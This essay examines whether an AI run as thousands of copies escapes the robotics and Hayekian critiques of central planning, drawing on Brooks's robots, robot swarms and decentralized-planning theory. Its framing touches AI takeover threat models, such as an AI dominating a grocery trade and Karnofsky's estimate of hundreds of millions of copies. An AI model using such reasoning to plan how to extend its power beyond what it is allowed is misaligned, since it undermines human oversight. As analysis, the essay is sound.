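# Many copies of one AI as a decentralized network of locally situated agents

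## The criticism of central planning and the reply that many copies do not plan centrally

A developer can run many copies of a trained AI model at once by loading the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, onto more machines. Each running session is an *instance*, or copy, of the model. Copies share the same weights and therefore the same general knowledge, but not what each has seen since it started. The instructions, observations, messages and notes that a copy is working from are its *context*, and nothing passes from one context to another unless somebody has built a channel for it.

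Running an AI as many copies bears on a dispute about how much even a very capable AI could achieve. The *situated critique*, which came from a school of robotics that developed in the 1980s, holds that competent action comes from continuous response to local conditions, not from plans computed on a central model of the world. It is directed at the *central planner*, a single decision-maker that gathers information, forms one model and issues instructions for others to carry out. If the critique is right, even a superhuman planner would keep making mistakes because of details that never reached it. The *many-copies reply* is that the critique doesn't apply to an AI running as thousands of instances, each in its own surroundings, because such an AI is not a central planner. Whether this reply succeeds depends a good deal on what the roboticists were objecting to.

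### Why stored plans go stale

The criticism of central planning began as an objection to slow robots. Shakey (built at SRI in California in the late 1960s), the Cart (Stanford) and Hilare (Toulouse) all sensed their surroundings first and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then used only this model to produce a path for the robot to follow. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) called this the sense-model-plan-act framework and pointed out that the robots had the most powerful computers available, specially prepared rooms and almost nothing moving around them. They were still excruciatingly slow. In Shakey's experiments, a person called the "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Only the angle of the sun changed in the Cart's world, but the moving shadows caused errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and made it fail.

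*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways a robot's planning can fail. Planning takes time, and the world may change before the plan is finished. A step may also turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the robot then carries on with the remaining steps in a situation they no longer fit. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop. Both failures occur because the robot relies on an internal state that represents the world, and that state stops matching the world. A more intelligent planner does not solve this unless it is also faster or better informed, because it still plans from outdated information.

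Rodney Brooks, who ran the mobile robot laboratory at MIT, instead divided a robot's control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself (Brooks, 1986, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*). The bottom layer only avoids contact with objects. The next makes the robot wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places that look reachable. A builder debugs a layer, then leaves it unchanged and adds another on top. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but if it is too slow to produce anything, the lower layer keeps steering the robot sensibly. The layers have no common memory. Brooks had a philosophical reason for this and also an engineering one, which was that when designers add processors and try to give them all equal access to one memory, the routing between processors and memory soon costs more than anything else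 in the system.

The robot Herbert worked this way. It wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from people's desks. One set of routines found a can by laser and drove the robot until its arm was lined up in front of it. The arm's own routines monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the routines that drove the robot. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found one. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves no detail out, provided that the robot senses it appropriately and often enough. Such a system is called *reactive* because it chooses each action from what it senses now, with little or no stored model or plan.

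Brooks reported that Herbert made more than a hundred successful pick-ups and did the whole job in one finale. Seven years later, Gat knew of no record of a flawless complete run, and of no later robot on the same architecture that had matched Herbert. Purely reactive robots also drove into walls. Sonar can glance off a smooth surface and return no echo, and a robot that remembered the wall from a moment ago would have done better. Around 1990, at least three research groups arrived more or less independently at a hybrid with fast feedback loops at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that chooses which loop to run. Brooks disliked such hybrids and thought they only pushed the limits of the reasoning system a little further off. But planning did come back, and what survives of the critique is the narrower claim that plans fail when a machine makes them away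 from where it will act and carries them out without checking what is happening.

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots contain about as much representation of the world as traditional ones, and that the real difference is their lack of central control. Brooks's own text supports this. He allowed partial models but excluded a central model and a "central locus of control". One of his robots, Toto, built a map of its surroundings from landmarks and used it to find its way, but the map was spread over many small units and no single part of the program managed it.

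### From robots to economies, and from there to AI

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made a related argument against proposals to run an economy from a planning board. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy uses is about particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock, or a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and they are lost in the statistics that reach a board, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek therefore thought decisions had to rest with the "man on the spot". He considered competition a form of planning too, divided among many separate people. But he added that the man on the spot cannot decide well on local knowledge alone. He also needs to know how his choices fit with everybody else's, and in a market he learns this from prices. When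 tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Together, the roboticist's and the economist's arguments imply a limit on the power of AI. If an AI set out to dominate a country's grocery trade, even a brilliant strategy would consist of a very large number of small acts, each depending on local facts such as which driver is ill, which landlord would take a lower rent, or which freezer is about to fail. More intelligence at the centre would let the planner infer more from each report, but would not ensure that the reports arrived, or arrived in time. On this view, the supply of local facts limits what such an AI can do, and more intelligence stops helping much well before the AI becomes omnipotent. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) drew this inference for language models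 in an essay that also ran in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, arguing that if Hayek was right about dispersed knowledge, even an all-powerful language model could not cope with it. Acemoglu was less sure that markets would keep using such knowledge in a decentralized way once the models were run by a few companies whose business is centralizing information.

One answer leaves the planner at the centre and improves its supply of facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI turns much local know-how into data that can travel, and that it also raises the amount a headquarters can take in. Their model has *N* sites, each with a local manager, and a headquarters that can process *K* of them. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. A manager working alone gets a share α of the return that the same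 effort would bring together with headquarters. If local knowledge can move and the sites are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 sites and α of one half, a headquarters that can process all 100 does better if joint direction raises returns by a factor of about 1.5. If it can process only ten, the condition requires a factor of about 15. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the centre may also do better at lower factors. If local knowledge cannot be transferred at all, the model gives Hayek's result that the people who hold the knowledge should own the assets.

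The formula is about incentives. Managers invest more when they own something, and copies of an AI own nothing, so λ and α do not carry over neatly to a network of copies. The ratio *N*/*K* does carry over, because it measures how far the world exceeds what the centre can attend to. The chapter's historical examples also show that local detail can reach the centre. In the 1980s, with computers far weaker than today's, Mrs. Fields Cookies practised a fairly pure kind of central planning. Its headquarters used an expert system and live forecasts of each shop's customers to direct when the shop mixed dough, which varieties it pushed and when it handed out free samples.

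### The reply, step by step

The many-copies reply is instead that a distant planner does lack the detail, so the copies that have it should make the decisions. The full argument has four premises.

1. Copies are cheap. Training a model is expensive, but once it exists, another instance costs only the computing time to run it.
2. Each copy can work where the facts are: in a vehicle, in one warehouse's order system, in one customer's correspondence.
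3. Each copy responds to what it meets there, and looks again after it has acted.
4. The copy that decides therefore already has the detail that the decision needs, and no centre has to collect it.

If the premises hold, the AI as a whole is not a central planner, and the situated critique does not limit it.

No single publication makes this whole argument, and the four steps are a reconstruction, but several works contain parts of it. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined supplied the first premise. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He was concerned with the number of copies and said little about local knowledge. Distributional AGI Safety, published by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues in December 2025, describes how general capability might arise from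 a network of agents none of which has it alone. Those agents have different skills and trade with one another, while copies of one model start out the same and differ only in what they have seen. Brooks's proposal to replace one large robot with many small ones and the later picture of a firm staffed by copies also contain parts of the argument.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig come closest, in a short passage on whether an economy run wholly by AI would still spread its decisions out. They give two reasons why it might. First, signals take time and links fail, so a local controller can beat a distant one when milliseconds count or when the distant one is on another planet. Second, nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so agents at the edge need some authority to act on surprises. They expect both reasons to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as communication and models improve.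 *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the chapter, objects that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to the edge. For instance, it could give the owner of a single restaurant the know-how in marketing and supply chains that a headquarters has, so the owner would have less need of one. Goldfarb was thinking of human owners, but the point also supports the many-copies reply, because a copy in the field has the same weights as a copy at head office and therefore the same general expertise.

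The second premise depends on what counts as a place. Brooks insisted on physical bodies. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, answered that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and cheaper ones in which to study complete agents. Language-model agents now do most of their work in such environments, where the premise is easy to grant. It is harder to grant for the loading dock. A copy working from a stock database has only the database's record of the stock, which may still list a pallet that a forklift crushed this morning. A person or a sensor still has to make that local fact available to the copy.

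### Planners multiplied, and places that do not add up

Brooks described his own designs as having "no reasoning systems". A current language-model agent is close to the opposite. It reads its context, reasons at some length, often writes itself a plan, takes an action, reads the result and reasons again. This is the sense-model-plan-act cycle, with the context serving as the model. The context can go stale, just as Shakey's map did. For example, one copy may open a file and think for several minutes about how to change it while another copy rewrites it. If the trouble with Shakey was that it planned on a stored model, then every one of a thousand instances has the same trouble.

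How much this weakens the reply depends on which version of the critique one holds. Under the strict version, in which reasoning over stored descriptions is itself the mistake, the reply fails because every copy still plans. On Müller's reading, the objection is to central control, so a thousand local planners with nobody above them are acceptable. They fit Hayek's view even better, since he recommended many separate planners. Gat's diagnosis suggests a middle position, which is probably the most useful. Whether a plan goes stale depends on how long it runs before the planner looks again, compared with how fast its surroundings change. A copy that checks after every step, in a setting that changes by the hour, can plan with little risk. In traffic, stopping to think could be fatal, which is why Gat's hybrids keep slow deliberation out of the fast loop.

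The other difficulty is that even perfectly reactive copies can each act well locally without acting strategically as a group. Suppose a thousand copies each negotiate with one supplier and get an excellent price. If nobody has tracked the total, they may have bought ten times what the company can use, or bid against one another. Strategy often requires a copy to accept a bad result for the sake of a better one elsewhere, or to wait for a signal, and nothing in its local situation shows when to do so. Strategy can also depend on a rival's intentions next year, which are distant, abstract and do not yet exist. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* (2020) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark as saying that the more a task concerns things of any of these kinds, the more evidence of inner models we should expect to find.

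Brooks ran into a small form of the problem inside single robots. In 1990 he listed among the unsolved questions how to get more than a dozen or so behaviours to cooperate productively. In Herbert, a network assigned control of the motors among fifteen arm behaviours according to priorities that a human designer had fixed beforehand. Copies of one model have something comparable in their common weights and instructions, which can make them act compatibly without communicating, but only in situations that the training or the instructions happened to cover. For everything else they need a substitute for Hayek's prices, and the four premises do not provide one.

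### Three arrangements and four questions

The possible substitutes depend on how the copies are connected. With a *coordinator*, one agent divides the work among the others and collects their results. In a *decentralized arrangement*, the agents exchange information with one another and decide for themselves. *Independent copies* work on the same task without exchanging anything. They are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring how much the connections improve a team's results. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count *n* links for a hub with *n* agents and *n*(*n* − 1) for full decentralization, counting each direction separately. A thousand copies would therefore need 1,000 links with a hub and 999,000 with full decentralization.

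A coordinator is sometimes a central planner. But one that gives the copies goals, receives short summaries, and lets them choose the means needs far less local detail than one that dictates every step. Many real systems fall between the two.

A *shared record*, such as a task list, a message board or a folder of notes, avoids most of the links between agents. Agents write to it and read from it instead of addressing one another, so a thousand copies need only a thousand connections. Herbert's routines used the world itself this way when the arm responded to what the wheels were doing. Unlike the world, a written record is a stored description, so it can go out of date, and then every copy that relies on it is wrong at the same time.

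Four questions make it possible to test the general reply against a particular case, such as a robot swarm, a fleet of driverless cars or a team of agents writing a program.

1. Who knows the local facts?
2. Who decides?
3. How does one copy's knowledge reach the others?
4. What do coordination, consistency and communication cost?

The reply holds only if the copies that have the local knowledge also make the decisions. In workshop slides for their chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) call "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making" the key principle of organizational design. If the copies see the facts but must wait for a ruling from above, the system is still centrally planned, though the planner has better information.

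The third question is harder than it looks, because local knowledge is often in a form that is useless elsewhere. Brooks praised a program called Pengi, which played a video game without tracking individual bees. It had only a category for the bee that was chasing it now. That is a simple way to avoid the bee, but a second player in another part of the maze can't use the information until somebody translates it into a position and a time. The translation takes effort, and whoever does it has to guess what the others will need.

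In the fourth question, *consistency* means the degree to which separate instances hold compatible beliefs and take compatible actions. Conferring before every move keeps copies consistent, but it uses more resources and loses the speed that was the reason for placing them locally. If they never confer, they may undo each other's work.

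## Small robots without a central planner

Brooks himself moved from one robot to many in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989), which proposed exploring the planets with swarms of small autonomous rovers instead of one large vehicle steered from Earth. The proposal is a close precursor of the many-copies reply, although most of the reasons for it concerned cost and reliability.

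### Cheap rovers and no ground control

Planetary rovers were expensive because they were heavy to launch and engineers built each one by hand. Rovers of one or two kilograms would reduce both costs. A factory could make many copies, and a single small rover might travel in the spare capacity of somebody else's launch.

Having many copies also makes each failure less serious. Losing a large rover ends the mission, so planners tend to keep it away from steep gravel and unknown ground, even where the science looks most interesting. With many small rovers, planners could design the mission expecting some to fail.

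Brooks and Flynn argued against controlling rovers from Earth because a radio signal to another planet and back takes minutes or hours. An operator can only send a position for a leg or a wheel and wait to learn what happened, while a rover that controls itself can sense the force on its leg and adjust immediately. They added that cutting the link would remove much of the communications equipment and the ground staff who keep it working, and that a simpler machine breaks less often. The "out of control" in the title means out of the control of a large organization on Earth.

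Their best evidence was Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing less than a kilogram, which two people built in twelve weeks with occasional help. Its control program had 57 state machines, small units that switch between a few fixed states depending on what they sense. Six identical copies of a leg controller, one for each leg, accounted for 48 of them. A raised leg swung forward and then came down. Whenever a leg swung forward, the other five, which were on the ground, moved back a little and pushed the body forward. Four more machines handled whiskers and balance. Only five had any central role. Two of these coordinated walking, one steered, and two made the robot follow people. So Genghis was already a small network of copies, each responding to its own leg, but it could walk only because a central unit triggered the legs in turn.

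Brooks and Flynn also imagined "gnat robots", whole robots on a silicon chip, cheap enough to scatter over a planet by the million and never collect. In one mission, the gnats hop around Mars at random, each testing for a particular chemical. A gnat that finds it anchors itself and raises a tiny reflector. An orbiter sweeps the surface with a laser and maps the reflections. The gnat decides to stop based on its own test, sends the orbiter at most two or three bits, and receives nothing back.

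These missions avoid most of the coordination problem because their results add up. Another chemical reading improves the map wherever it comes from, and a hundred rovers piling up lunar soil to shield a later crew can mostly ignore one another. Purchases from a thousand suppliers do not add up this way. People also choose the goal of each mission before launch, such as which chemical the gnats should look for.

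### "Not centralized" does not specify a design

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) criticized Brooks's approach in *Selling Nonapples* because most of its principles are negative: no central model, no planning, no common clock. Each principle rules out one design and leaves a vast number of others. It is like telling a wagon-builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire to use "nonwood", which could be iron but could also be water. A common clock is one way to stop processes from interfering with each other, and a designer who removes it has to choose another. In Brooks's robots, the programmer had to work out the coordination by hand, writing the module that lifts a blocked leg higher and then making sure that all the modules together produced a robot that walked.

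Brooks had partly conceded this. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him as writing that there is "no a priori guarantee" that useful overall behaviour will emerge from small units, though careful design often produces it.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was the work of Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist at Stanford who had criticized Brooks's architecture. Thrun thought that insisting on having no central model made robotics pointlessly hard. For instance, two places in a corridor may look the same to a robot's sensors, and then the robot can tell them apart only from a record of how it got there. Thrun extended the programming language C++ so that variables could hold probability distributions and programmers could leave gaps for the system to fill by learning from examples. With this language he wrote the program for a small mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, and the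 robot needed less than two hours of training. He estimated that comparable systems took at least a hundred times as much code. He also needed only 52 lines to rewrite a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position.

The other exhibit was Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race for Thrun's team in October 2005. The race was organized by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the teams learned the course only two hours before the start. Orenstein (2005) reported in *Computerized Car Is Champ* that Stanley covered the 132 miles in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. Five of the 23 finalists finished, and the winners received $2 million. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Stanley* that the software relied mostly on machine learning and probabilistic reasoning.

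Stanley shows that a machine with a model of its surroundings can act quickly in a messy outdoor setting, which Shakey could not. It is weaker evidence against decentralization, because Stanley was a single car that carried its model with it and did not have to report to a distant planner. Its software modules also ran asynchronously, which is one of the "nons" Yudkowsky complained about. The car and the mail robot are separate pieces of evidence, since one commenter who looked for Thrun's language in the team's account of the race found no mention of it.

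The strongest reply came from a commenter called Shane, who had once asked a robotics researcher about Brooks's architecture. The researcher had led a German team that won the robot football world cup. He said that people liked the architecture because it worked very well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that as far as he knew all the top teams were using it. This account is second-hand, but it contradicts Yudkowsky's statement that commercial systems rarely used the architecture because it was nearly impossible to program. Yudkowsky said he would treat his information as unsettled, and suggested that the approach might work for a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from Brooks's company iRobot, but not for a driverless car. He had already conceded in the essay that the Roomba, as he understood it, used the architecture, and that it had no doubt earned more than the race's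 prize money.

Another commenter pointed out that markets also have no central processor and seem to work. Yudkowsky answered that the space of "asynchronous" designs was so large that it was bound to contain some good ones, and that anyone who could find one was welcome to use it. Hayek's argument meets the objection because he identified a specific mechanism, prices, rather than just the absence of a planning board.

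The many-copies reply still falls short because its premises include nothing to take the place of prices. Two Harvard robot swarms, both described in 2014 papers, each had a specific mechanism and a proof that the group would finish its task.

### A thousand robots that form a shape

Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal built 1,024 Kilobots, robots about three centimetres across that use vibrating motors to shuffle across a table. A Kilobot moves imprecisely and can't measure how far it has gone. It communicates with robots within ten centimetres by bouncing infrared light off the table. It estimates their distance from the strength of the signal but can't sense their direction.

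Every robot ran the same program, which contained a picture of the shape to form. The robots began packed together in a group. A person then placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the group to mark where the shape should go and which way it should face. From there the process ran without help:

1. The seeds send out a number, which goes up as it passes from robot to robot. Each robot therefore has a rough measure of its distance from the seeds.
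2. By comparing its number with its neighbours' numbers, a robot works out whether it is on the outer edge of the group. Robots on the edge start moving at random times, so that they don't all set off at once.
3. A moving robot follows the edge of the group, using its distance from stationary robots as a guide, until it reaches the seeds.
4. There it listens to at least three stationary robots that already have coordinates and are not in a straight line. From their coordinates and distances it calculates its own position.
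5. It compares this position with the picture. Once inside the shape, it keeps going until it is about to leave again or is next to a stopped robot with the same number as its own. Then it stops for good, and later robots can use it as a reference point.

The full swarm formed two different shapes, each in about 12 hours. The team ran 11 more experiments with smaller groups, and every trial finished without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot. The basic procedure wasn't enough to achieve this, because rare faults are certain to occur when a thousand robots run for many hours. A robot with a stuck motor could block everyone behind it. A robot pushed by another would keep broadcasting its old coordinates, and the error would spread to all the robots that relied on them. Neither robot could detect its own fault, but both faults changed the distances between neighbours in recognizable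 ways, so the designers had robots check one another. Slow robots still caused traffic jams, and small position errors still added up to a visible warp in the finished shape.

No robot in this swarm has a map of the whole group, and none gives orders. The robots stay organized using a shared coordinate system, which they extend outward from the seeds one neighbour at a time. This requires little communication, but a robot can be consistent with its neighbours and still be in the wrong place.

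### Termite robots and their traffic rules

The robots of the TERMES project build with bricks, so each robot changes the structure that the others have to work on. Each is 17.5 centimetres long and can carry one foam brick, climb a step one brick high, and place a brick next to itself at its own level. A misplaced brick can easily ruin the job by creating a cliff that no robot can climb or a gap too tight to fill. Knowing where a brick can safely go seems to require information about distant parts of the structure. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011) noted in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* that this information easily becomes outdated as other robots build.

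The difficult reasoning happens before the robots start. A user specifies the finished structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into a flat map. The map gives the final height of the stack at each site and an arrow for the direction of travel between each pair of neighbouring sites. The compiler tries arrows one row at a time and backtracks whenever they form a loop or create a site that robots cannot both enter and exit. It either finds a workable map or establishes that there is none. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, which is one reason not to leave the search to the robots. Every robot receives the same map before starting.

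A robot fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure until it finds the entrance, climbs on and moves along the arrows. Let *h* be the present height of a stack and *H* its final height, and let site 0 be the one where the robot is standing. As Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, set out the rule, the robot may add its brick at site 0 only if all of these hold:

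- *h*₀ < *H*₀, so the stack is unfinished;
- for every site *i* with an arrow leading into site 0, *hᵢ* > *h*₀ or *hᵢ* = *Hᵢ*, so the stacks behind are already higher or finished;
- for every site *i* to which an arrow leads from site 0, *hᵢ* = *h*₀ or |*Hᵢ* − *H*₀| > 1, so the stacks ahead are level with this one, unless the final design has a cliff there that robots never cross.

The robot then moves one site forward and puts the brick on the site it just left. To do this, it needs only the heights of the adjacent stacks and its own position, which it gets by counting sites from the entrance. Infrared sensors read a black-and-white pattern on the bricks, a tilt sensor detects climbs and descents, and ultrasound detects the structure's edge and other robots nearby.

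The rule works because every robot follows it. If the stacks next to a robot have certain heights, bricks farther away must already be in place, or the neighbouring ones could not be there. Identical programming thus replaces some of the messages the robots would otherwise need, which is encouraging for a network of copies. The bricks themselves replace the rest. Justin Werfel told GBH in *Robot Construction Workers Take Their Cues From Termites* (2014) that the robots coordinate indirectly, by changing an environment they share, which biologists call stigmergy. The structure is a shared record that, unlike the task list of a team of language-model agents, cannot go out of date, although a robot's sensors can misread it.

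In theory, extra robots save a lot of time. Suppose a structure has *N* bricks on a single path, and fetching a brick takes *L* steps. According to the 2011 paper, one robot needs on the order of *N*(√*N* + *L*) to *N*(*N* + *L*) steps, while *N* robots that never get in each other's way need only on the order of *N* + *L*. Ignoring constant factors, if there are 100 bricks and each takes 100 steps to fetch, one robot needs at least 11,000 steps and 100 robots need about 200.

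The hardware was far from this ideal. The team had three robots and 48 bricks. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours, taking about 20 minutes each time. It picked up a brick on all 36 attempts, but people corrected minor errors by hand, and six times they had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. Three robots working together did better in filmed runs, one of which lasted 31 minutes and included 16 brick placements without an error. Werfel told GBH that a trident of only eight bricks took half an hour. Throughout, a person put out a new brick each time a robot took one, and replaced the batteries.

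The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* reported that if one robot breaks or leaves, the others are unaffected. The designers were more cautious in the technical supplement, where they wrote that a robot can leave without harm but that coping with a complete breakdown or a misaligned brick would require better sensors and new abilities. The Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm* acknowledged that in 2014 nobody had yet run the TERMES procedure on a very large swarm. The proof covers any number of robots, but it assumes that each one follows the rule.

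### Local execution of a goal set centrally

Both swarms combine *local execution* with a *centrally set goal*. Each robot chooses its next action from what it senses nearby, but somebody decides in one place, before the robots start, what the result should be. For the Kilobots, the goal was the picture and the position of the seeds, and for TERMES it was the user's design. In O'Reilly's *Building structures with robot swarms*, Werfel described the long-term aim as giving robots material and a picture, then being able to walk away.

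Werfel and colleagues argued that the compiled map is not a plan in the traditional sense, because it does not list actions for each robot and works for any number of robots and many building orders. They demonstrated this by adding and removing bricks during construction, in ways the rules allowed. The robots could still complete the structure without any special response, whereas a stored sequence of moves would have failed in the way Gat described. Still, a program that could examine the whole structure at once fixed the final place of every brick in advance, leaving the robots to determine only who did what and when.

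This division of labour weakens the situated critique in one respect. The compiler worked without knowing which robot would run low on power or arrive late at a junction. But the designers had also removed much of the local detail from the world. They shaped the bricks to fit the robots, put magnets in them to pull them into line, and painted markings on them for the sensors. Brooks had complained that Shakey's rooms were specially prepared, and the TERMES workspace was also specially prepared.

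Local facts that affect the goal itself are harder to handle. If the ground under a planned wall turns out to be soft, or nobody needs the wall any more, a TERMES robot has no way to detect this and no rule that would let it change the design. The swarm would keep following its rules correctly while building the wrong thing. Its goal can become outdated, just as a plan can.

Some TERMES procedures leave part of the design open. In one, robots lay a straight path and add side paths of random length, and a robot marks a finished side path by stacking a second brick on it. In another, they choose what to build at the end of each side path, such as a small fort or a tower, and later robots can tell which structure to build from the number of raised bricks along the path. This is real collective choice, recorded in the bricks, but the robots choose at random from a list that the user supplied,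 and the site doesn't affect the odds.

Central control during the work has advantages that these swarms lack. According to *Self-organizing robots*, a Harvard press release on TERMES, an overhead view or frequent communication can make a group more efficient and help it recover quickly from problems. But such systems become harder to run as they grow, and the whole system can fail if its central controller does. Nagpal thought the best arrangement might lie somewhere between central and decentralized control, and that TERMES had shown the decentralized extreme to be possible.

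Rubenstein wanted robots to choose a shape to suit their surroundings, as fire ants do when they reach water and form a bridge without needing a picture of one. In National Geographic's *A Swarm of a Thousand Cooperative Self Organising Robots*, he called this "a whole other level of intelligence" and said that roboticists did not really understand how to achieve it. A copy of a language model could recognize the water and propose a bridge. But a thousand copies at different points along the bank might each propose a different bridge, and they would then have to agree on one.

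## Two agents and two doors: what acting together costs in theory

If a thousand copies each propose a different bridge, they need a way to settle on one. Planning researchers study this problem with two agents, two doors and a tiger, a setting small enough that a reader can check every number by hand.

The setting is an example of a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by these parts:

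- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent, and a table with the probability of every next state, given the present state and the *joint action*, which is the combination of what all the agents do;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a table of their probabilities, so that two agents in the same situation may observe different things;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
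- a horizon, which is the number of steps the agents have.

An agent's *policy* is a rule that picks its next action from everything it has observed so far. The problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. No agent has interests of its own, so the team never fails because of conflicting aims. This is a generous description of many copies of one AI, and it leaves information as the only problem for the many-copies reply.

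In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003) adapted the tiger problem, an older puzzle for one agent, to two agents. The agents stand in a corridor with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with riches. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Each agent knows the other's policy but not what the other has heard, and copies of an AI with the same weights are in much the same position.

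| What the two agents do | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the door to the riches | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the door to the riches, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |
| Both listen | −2 |

### What one message is worth

Suppose two identical copies have each listened once, and each now opens the door that its own signal favours. Both signals are correct with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they differ with probability 0.255. The expected reward for this step is

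0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2.

Now let the copies compare signals first, free of charge. If the signals agree, they open that door together. If not, they listen again. The expected reward becomes

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ +12.8.

The message is therefore worth about 25 points. This comparison somewhat overstates its value, because silent copies that understood the payoffs would not open a door yet. Their best choice after one signal is to listen again, which scores −2. Compared with that choice, the message is worth about 15 points.

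Most of the gain comes from opening the same door, not from better information. Suppose copy A tells copy B which door to open, and B obeys and ignores its own signal. They open the right door together 85% of the time, which gives 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5. Pooling both signals adds only another 3.3 points. In this problem, following one copy's signal and discarding the other's does far better than letting each copy act on its own. This counts against the fourth premise of the many-copies reply, that the copy on the spot already has the detail its decision needs. Each copy here has a good local signal, but it also needs the other copy's signal, or at least the other copy's decision.

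Having the same weights doesn't fill this gap. Both copies have the same policy, but they receive different inputs and so take different actions. The weights could instead contain a convention, such as always opening the left door. The copies would then agree without a message, but they would be ignoring their evidence about where the tiger is, and the expected reward would be −15.

The problem gets worse with more copies, because each is as likely to make a mistake as before and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends the payoffs to any number of agents. The team earns 20 times the share of agents that open the good door, minus 2 times the share that listen. It also incurs a penalty if anyone opens the tiger's door, from 100 for a single mistaken agent down to 50 if every agent makes the mistake. With ten silent copies acting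 on one signal each, the chance that at least one opens the tiger's door is 80%. With a thousand, about 150 will open it, and the expected reward is about −70.

The copies lose less by not communicating when they have more time. Suppose each copy listens twice without communicating, then opens a door on the third step only if its two signals agreed. The expected total over the three steps, including the penalty for listening, is about +5.2. Copies that pool their four signals, and listen again if these are tied, get about +13.0, so communicating now adds about 8 points.

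Better hearing also helps. If each copy's signal were correct more than about 90% of the time, silent copies would do better to open a door after one signal than to keep listening. More intelligence would not have the same effect, because reasoning cannot improve the accuracy of a single signal that is correct 85% of the time.

A silent copy can also end up with outdated evidence, as Shakey did when a block was moved, but here a teammate causes the change. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, and each agent's next observation is equally likely to be left or right. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) points out that an agent that was listening cannot tell that this has happened. A copy that has heard the tiger on the left twice would normally be 97% sure the tiger is there. If its partner has opened a door in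 the meantime, the true probability is 50%.

### Finding the best joint policy

A designer could try to avoid messages by working out excellent policies in advance. The tiger problem has 729 pairs of policies to compare for two steps, about 4.8 million for three, and about 200 trillion for four. The number grows this fast because a policy has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences doubles with each step.

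Bernstein and colleagues proved that no shortcut works in general. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of that length. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a power of the length, though the time may grow faster. NEXP is larger still, and includes problems whose solutions can take exponential time just to write down. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

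Planning is P-complete for one agent that can see the state of the world and PSPACE-complete for one agent with unreliable senses. For two agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no algorithm can solve every two-agent problem of this kind in polynomial time. If, as most specialists believe, NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

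The jump from one agent to two is so large because each agent in a team also has to estimate what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has heard. A single agent can summarize everything it has heard as one probability that the tiger is on the left. For a team, Nair and colleagues had each agent track the probability of every combination of the tiger's position and the partner's history of observations. After ten signals, there are 2,048 combinations.

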